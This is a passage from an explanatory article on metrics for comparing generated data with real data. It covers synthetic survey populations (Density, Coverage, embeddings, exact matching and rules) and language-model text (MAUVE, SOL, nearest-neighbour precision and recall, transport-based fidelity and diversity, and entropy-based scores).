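Density counts the balls that contain each generated point, so repeated real records can inflate it. If 500 real records share a combination and *k* is 5, every generated copy of that combination lies in at least 500 balls. Density divides the average count by *k*, so a model that produced only such copies would have a Density of at least 100. The formulas for a perfect model's Density and Coverage also no longer hold, since they assume that each ball contains exactly *k* real neighbours.

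Clipped Density works better here because it caps every radius at the median. If more than half of the reference records share their combination with at least *k* others, the median radius is zero and the score counts only exact copies, so the licensed child fails. In a smaller survey with more unique records, the median would be √2 or more and the child would pass again.

### Order, weights and learned embeddings

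The example treats every change of category as equally large. One can instead treat age as ordered, for instance by numbering the 17 Korean age groups and scaling the numbers from 0 to 1, which puts adjacent groups 1/16 apart. If a child aged 5 to 10 has an otherwise identical neighbour aged 11 to 15, the child's ball has a radius of 1/16 and no longer contains the same child with a licence.

But this causes an error elsewhere. A licensed driver aged 16 to 20 whose nearest neighbour is identical except for being aged 21 to 25 also has a ball with a radius of 0.06, and that ball contains a licensed driver aged 11 to 15. The ordering correctly places 15 close to 16, but the law on driving changes abruptly between those two age groups.

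Räisä and colleagues kept categories as unordered one-hot vectors in their tests of metrics, reasoning that a score should not depend on the order of the categories or columns. They rescaled numerical columns to a standard deviation of 1. This also implies a weighting, because a change of category then counts as much as a difference of 1.4 standard deviations in income.

Attributes can also be weighted unintentionally. In Kim and Bansal's data, means of transport and departure time both have the value "none" for 27.87 percent of people, presumably the same people, so whether someone travels regularly counts twice. Finer categories also give an attribute more weight, because people are more likely to differ on it. Two randomly chosen people in these data differ in age group 93 percent of the time, but in gender only half the time.

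One could choose the weights deliberately, for instance by multiplying the licence entries by 2 so that a change of licence is a distance of 2√2. That would exclude the licensed child in the example, but it would also double the distance between adults with and without licences, although both exist. Whether a licence is possible depends on age, and a fixed weight for each attribute cannot represent that. An embedding that gives each category its own vector has the same limit if the distance only sums the differences between attributes. An embedding of the whole record could in principle place a licensed child far from real children and a licensed adult close to real adults.

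There is some evidence on how the design of a learned embedding matters. Kwon and Kim (2023), in *Enhancing Deep Generative Models for Distinguishing Sampling Zeros and Structural Zeros*, trained five kinds of network to fill in hidden attributes. They used the resulting embeddings to compute distance-based training penalties for a population generator, so the precision and recall below describe the generator:

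| Embedding network | Accuracy, one attribute hidden | Accuracy, five hidden | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense layers | 0.818 | 0.729 | 0.860 | 0.758 | 0.806 |
| LSTM | 0.844 | 0.848 | 0.867 | 0.749 | 0.804 |
| Multi-head attention | 0.843 | 0.842 | 0.878 | 0.773 | 0.822 |
| Sequence-to-sequence | 0.834 | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.781 | 0.832 |
| Transformer | 0.846 | 0.850 | 0.898 | 0.781 | 0.838 |

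The Transformer was best at both tasks. But the LSTM was almost as good at filling in attributes and led to the lowest F1 of the five, so accuracy on hidden attributes is a poor predictor of how useful the distances are. Kwon and Kim also list a generator in the original one-hot space, with an F1 of 0.793, but it had no penalty, so the comparison cannot show that embeddings are better than one-hot vectors.

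Kim and Bansal's earlier results give less reason to expect a large benefit from embeddings. Their improvements in recall were almost identical when they measured distances between one-hot vectors instead. They also warn that an embedding can place an infeasible combination closer to the survey data than a feasible one. A network trained only on real people has no examples of licensed children in its training data, so training doesn't determine where the embedding should place them.

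α-precision and β-recall came closest to detecting an error in one dimension among many, possibly because they use a trained embedding. However, Räisä and colleagues point out that unless researchers agree on a standard network, every choice in the network's design and training becomes another setting of the metric. Two teams could then get different precision for the same synthetic population. An embedding also doesn't prevent zero radii, since identical records have identical embeddings.

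### Turning texts into histograms

Two texts are rarely identical, so exact matching would give almost every language model a precision of zero. Counting shared runs of words is less strict but misses paraphrases. Scores computed for each text separately do not measure diversity.

Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, took 3,000 web texts and gradually replaced them with copies of a single text. Generative perplexity, which is low when another language model assigns a text high probability, improved from 14.1 to 8.9 as the variety disappeared. The score usually reported with it, which measures the variety of words within each text, hardly changed.

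*MAUVE* (2021) was an early way to compare whole collections of texts. It embeds the human and generated texts with a language model, groups all the embeddings into clusters, and counts how many texts of each kind fall in each cluster. This turns an endless set of possible texts into two histograms, *P* for the human texts and *Q* for the generated ones. The method then mixes the histograms in varying proportions and measures how far each lies from the mixture:

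$$R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda) Q, \qquad \big(D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,R_\lambda),\; D_{KL}(P\,\|\,R_\lambda)\big)$$

As λ runs from 0 to 1, these pairs trace a curve of the kind Djolonga and colleagues studied. The MAUVE score is the area under such a curve, and a higher score means the histograms are more similar.

The area stays the same when *P* and *Q* are swapped, so, like the FID, it can't distinguish missed modes from infeasible outputs. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (Le Bronnec, Verine et al., 2024) demonstrated this with news articles. The reference contained articles about world news and sport. One test set contained only world news, so it lacked half of the reference. Another contained equal numbers of articles on world news, sport, business and science, so half of it was on topics outside the reference. MAUVE gave the two sets almost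 identical scores.

In the first case, the test set occupies half of the reference histogram, and in the second, the roles are reversed. With perfect clusters, the two areas would therefore be equal, so a near-tie is expected. *A Semiotics-Aware Framework for Evaluating Fidelity and Coverage in Natural Language Generation* (2026) also criticizes MAUVE for conflating quality and diversity.

Kornhardt and colleagues found further problems with MAUVE. For a fixed model and data set, the score changed with the number of texts and clusters. At the usual setting of one cluster per ten texts, it was still changing at 5,000 texts. The standard version represents a text by the network's state at the last word, and it did not detect when the researchers replaced words at the beginning with random ones. Averaging over all positions helped, but the score was then close to zero when they inserted a meaningless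 marker at a rate of 10 percent, so it could not distinguish moderate from severe damage.

Their own score, SOL, represents a text by the network's states at every position and measures a distance between the two collections. It is more stable than MAUVE, but it is also a single number, and in their version of the news test it rose both when they removed sport and when they added new topics.

They also compared both scores with human rankings of eight combinations of model and sampling method. Using the same embedding, SOL had a rank correlation of 0.881 with judgements of how human the texts seemed, and MAUVE had 0.857. This is the smallest difference possible with eight systems. With a newer embedding, the correlations rose to 0.952 for SOL and 0.881 for MAUVE.

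### Nearest neighbours among texts

Le Bronnec and colleagues applied the nearest-neighbour method for images to language models, with few changes. They embedded 4,000 reference texts and 4,000 generated ones with the last layer of GPT-2 Large. They reduced the number of dimensions, keeping 90 percent of the variance, and drew balls with *k* = 4. Both scores levelled off at about 3,000 texts.

In the news test, recall was low for the set with a missing topic and precision was low for the set with extra topics, so the two measures distinguished the failures that MAUVE had merged. In a second test, models continued web texts from their first ten words. Models tuned to follow instructions had higher precision and lower recall than the same models before tuning. Larger models had higher recall.

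In a second experiment, the models wrote short biographies in the style of Wikipedia. Including more examples in the prompt raised precision for both kinds of model and also raised recall for the instruction-tuned ones, up to a plateau. Part of the instruction-tuned models' low recall was therefore due to the prompts. A chat model's recall score depends on the prompt as well as the model.

Where no reference collection exists, one model's output can serve as the reference for another's. Le Bronnec and colleagues did this for 50 creative writing prompts:

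| Model under test | Reference model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama-2 70B Chat | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Swapping the two models swaps precision and recall, as expected, apart from small differences. Almost everything Mistral wrote resembled something Llama wrote, but a smaller share of Llama's texts resembled something Mistral wrote. This does not show that Llama's additional texts were good, because the reference is only another model.

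These models are now old, and the check against human opinion was weak. Le Bronnec and colleagues used GPT-3.5 in place of human raters. They also left the instruction-tuned models out of the comparison between precision and rated quality, because GPT-3.5 rated them uniformly high. They acknowledge that another embedding could change the precision and recall scores.

A more recent study deals with part of the embedding problem by adding a human baseline. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) measured how much of a set of human answers a model's answers cover. It divided the result by how much a second set of human answers covers. For uses of a rope, for example, it compared 2,000 human answers with 2,000 other human answers and with 2,000 answers from a model. With one embedding, other humans covered 88.9 percent and the models covered 35.2 percent on average, which gives a ratio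 of 0.396. The average ratios over ten combinations of model and temperature were:

| Task | MPNet embedding | MiniLM | BGE-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 0.396 | 0.394 | 0.336 |
| Lists of words | 0.432 | 0.417 | 0.499 |
| Short stories | 0.527 | 0.590 | 0.584 |

The exact ratio depends on the embedding, but under all three embeddings the models fall well below the human baseline and the tasks rank in the same order. A larger radius raises the coverage of both humans and models, so the study relies on the ratio. For synthetic populations, held-out survey records can serve as the baseline.

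### Fidelity and diversity as transport costs

Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, do not use balls. They are more interested in judging collections of text that others will use for training than in ranking language models. They start from the Wasserstein distance *W*, which measures how much probability mass must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another, and divide it into two parts.

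They first summarise each collection as a set of weighted points, such as the centres of its topics. Let the evaluated collection *G* have points θ<sub>i</sub> with weights α<sub>i</sub>, and the reference *H* have points η<sub>j</sub>. Moving every θ<sub>i</sub> to the nearest reference point costs

$$C = \sum_i \alpha_i \min_j d(\theta_i, \eta_j)$$

This move ignores how much mass each reference point should receive. Getting the amounts right as well costs *W*(*G*, *H*), which is at least as much. The two scores are

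$$\text{fidelity} = e^{-C/\kappa}, \qquad \text{diversity} = e^{-(W(G,H)-C)/\kappa}$$

where κ is the average distance between two random draws from the reference. Both scores are at most 1, and their product depends only on the total distance *W*.

Suppose the reference is half sport and half politics, and the two topics are one unit apart, so κ is 0.5. Recipes are a third topic, one unit from both.

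| Evaluated texts | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| All sport | 1 | 0.37 |
| 97 percent sport, 3 percent politics | 1 | 0.39 |
| 25 percent sport, 25 percent politics, 50 percent recipes | 0.37 | 1 |

The scores distinguish a missing topic from an added one. Diversity also hardly improves when a few political texts appear, whereas support recall would jump from 0.5 to 1. However, *C* is the same average that Vashist and colleagues call Chamfer-Fidelity, so in high dimensions, texts near the centre of the data could get fidelity scores that are too high here too.

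Wang and colleagues tested the scores on academic papers and Wikipedia articles with known subject labels. They made ten collections, each with ten subjects, and used half of the texts in each subject as the reference. They built sets from the other half with one subject, then two, and so on up to ten. Diversity should rise as subjects are added, while fidelity should stay level.

Diversity rose in all ten collections, by 0.013 to 0.025 per added subject. Fidelity showed no significant trend in eight of them and rose slightly in the other two. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues replaced the reference subjects one at a time with unrelated ones, and fidelity fell by slightly less than 0.01 per subject replaced.

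Both scores move in the right direction, but the changes are small. According to the fitted slopes, keeping only one of the ten subjects lowers diversity by about 0.12 to 0.22. Replacing every subject lowers fidelity by about 0.1. A score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of fresh real text, which Wang and colleagues report for each collection.

Their second experiment used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with about 7,400 training examples. GPT-4.1 repeatedly rewrote a small share of these problems, called seeds, and newer OpenAI models wrote the solutions. Each seed had 999 rewrites when 0.1 percent of the problems were used as seeds, and nine when 10 percent were used. All seven resulting data sets were about the same size, so they differed mainly in variety. The reference set had one rewrite of every original problem, because comparing the rewrites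 with the human originals would have mixed differences in style with differences in variety.

These texts did not form clear clusters, so Wang and colleagues computed the scores on the individual embeddings. They then fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on each data set and tested the resulting models on new problems. The accuracy of the seven models correlated with the diversity of their training data at 0.973. The correlation with fidelity, −0.67, was not statistically significant.

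This result is useful because calculating a diversity score takes much less compute than training a model. But the seven data sets came from one procedure in which only the number of seeds changed. Anything else that rises steadily with the number of seeds would also correlate strongly with accuracy. The experiment doesn't show whether researchers can use the score to choose between data sets made in different ways.

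It is also unclear how much the new scores improve on the old ones. Wang and colleagues computed Le Bronnec and colleagues' precision and recall on the five Wikipedia collections, using two different embeddings, and got results similar to those from the new scores. Support recall ignores proportions in theory, but they observe that its nearest-neighbour estimate responds to proportions in practice.

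### Separating missing topics from repetitive ones

A model can cover every topic and still write nearly the same text each time a topic comes up. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* calls this mode shrinkage and has a separate score for it. The entropy *H* of a distribution is the average of −log of its own density, and is high when the data are spread out. The cross-entropy CE(*A*, *B*) is the average of −log of *B*'s density over draws from *A*, and is high when *A* produces things that are rare under *B*. With *P* for the real and *Q* for the generated distribution, the three scores are

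$$\text{PCE} = \text{CE}(Q,P) - H(P), \qquad \text{RCE} = \text{CE}(P,Q) - H(P), \qquad \text{RE} = H(Q) - H(P)$$

Precision cross-entropy (PCE) is high when the model produces unlikely data. Recall cross-entropy (RCE) is high when common real data are rare in the output. Recall entropy (RE) is negative when the output varies too little. All three are zero for a perfect model.

The paper illustrates the idea with Gaussians in ten dimensions. The real one has a variance of 1, and the model's variance is too small or too large. Working out the three scores gives:

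| Model's variance | PCE | RCE | RE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −3.8 | 8.1 | −6.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 1.6 | 4.6 |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the real data, which equals PCE minus RE, is 3.2 for the narrow model and 2.9 for the wide one, so it barely distinguishes them. But PCE and RE have opposite signs in the two cases. A negative PCE means that the output is more typical than real data, which is not a good result. For a single record, a very negative value can indicate that the model copied a training example.

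In practice the densities are unknown, and the paper estimates them from the distance *D<sub>k</sub>* to the *k*-th nearest neighbour. Most of the constants cancel. In *d* dimensions with large samples, PCE is approximately

$$\text{PCE} \approx d\,\Big(\overline{\log D_k(\text{generated} \to \text{real})} - \overline{\log D_k(\text{real} \to \text{real})}\Big)$$

where the bars are averages.

The main tests used photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. When the researchers reduced the variety of a diffusion model's images by increasing its guidance, RE changed strongly, while Coverage, recall cover and RCE changed only slightly. When they removed classes from the generated images, 100 at a time, Coverage, recall cover and RCE changed, while RE stayed roughly constant. PCE had a correlation of at least 0.7 with human judgements of realism on both datasets, although precision cover and the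 Fréchet distance did about as well.

The triple would be attractive for text, where repetitive answers within a topic are a common complaint, but results on photographs don't show that it works there. The estimator fails for survey categories because any combination that more than *k* people share gives a distance of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Computing the entropies directly from the shares of each combination avoids distances, but then a single generated structural zero makes PCE infinite, and a single real combination that the model never produces makes RCE infinite. PCE would be infinite both for a model that generates one six-year-old car owner in a million people and for a model that generates only six-year-old car owners.

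### Choosing between matching, rules and embeddings

Exact matching is the best choice when the reference contains nearly all the combinations that occur, and the Good–Turing estimate shows whether it does. The calculation that gave an upper limit of 24.8 percent for the Korean surveys' missing mass gives 2.6 percent for Montreal's travel survey, so exact matching there would wrongly reject few of the people a perfect model generates. Exact matching is useless for tables in which almost every record is unique.

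Rules are better than distances wherever someone can state what is impossible. A rule about age and licences rejects the licensed child no matter how close the nearest real child is. Rules can also check some kinds of text. Verine and colleagues checked programs for correctness, and in the GSM8K experiment, Wang and colleagues checked that each answer was a positive integer. An embedding would probably not separate an answer of 72 from one of 73, since the two solutions would read almost identically. But rules are little help in measuring recall, and nobody can write a list of rules for a good story.

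That leaves embeddings for open-ended text and for tables too detailed to match. In a table, it makes sense to apply the rules first and use distances only for the records that pass, because distance is worst at detecting a single impossible value. A planner can test an embedding before relying on it, for example by giving every child in a set of held-out survey records a driving licence and scoring the altered records as if a model had generated them. If precision hardly falls, the embedding cannot detect that error in a model's output.
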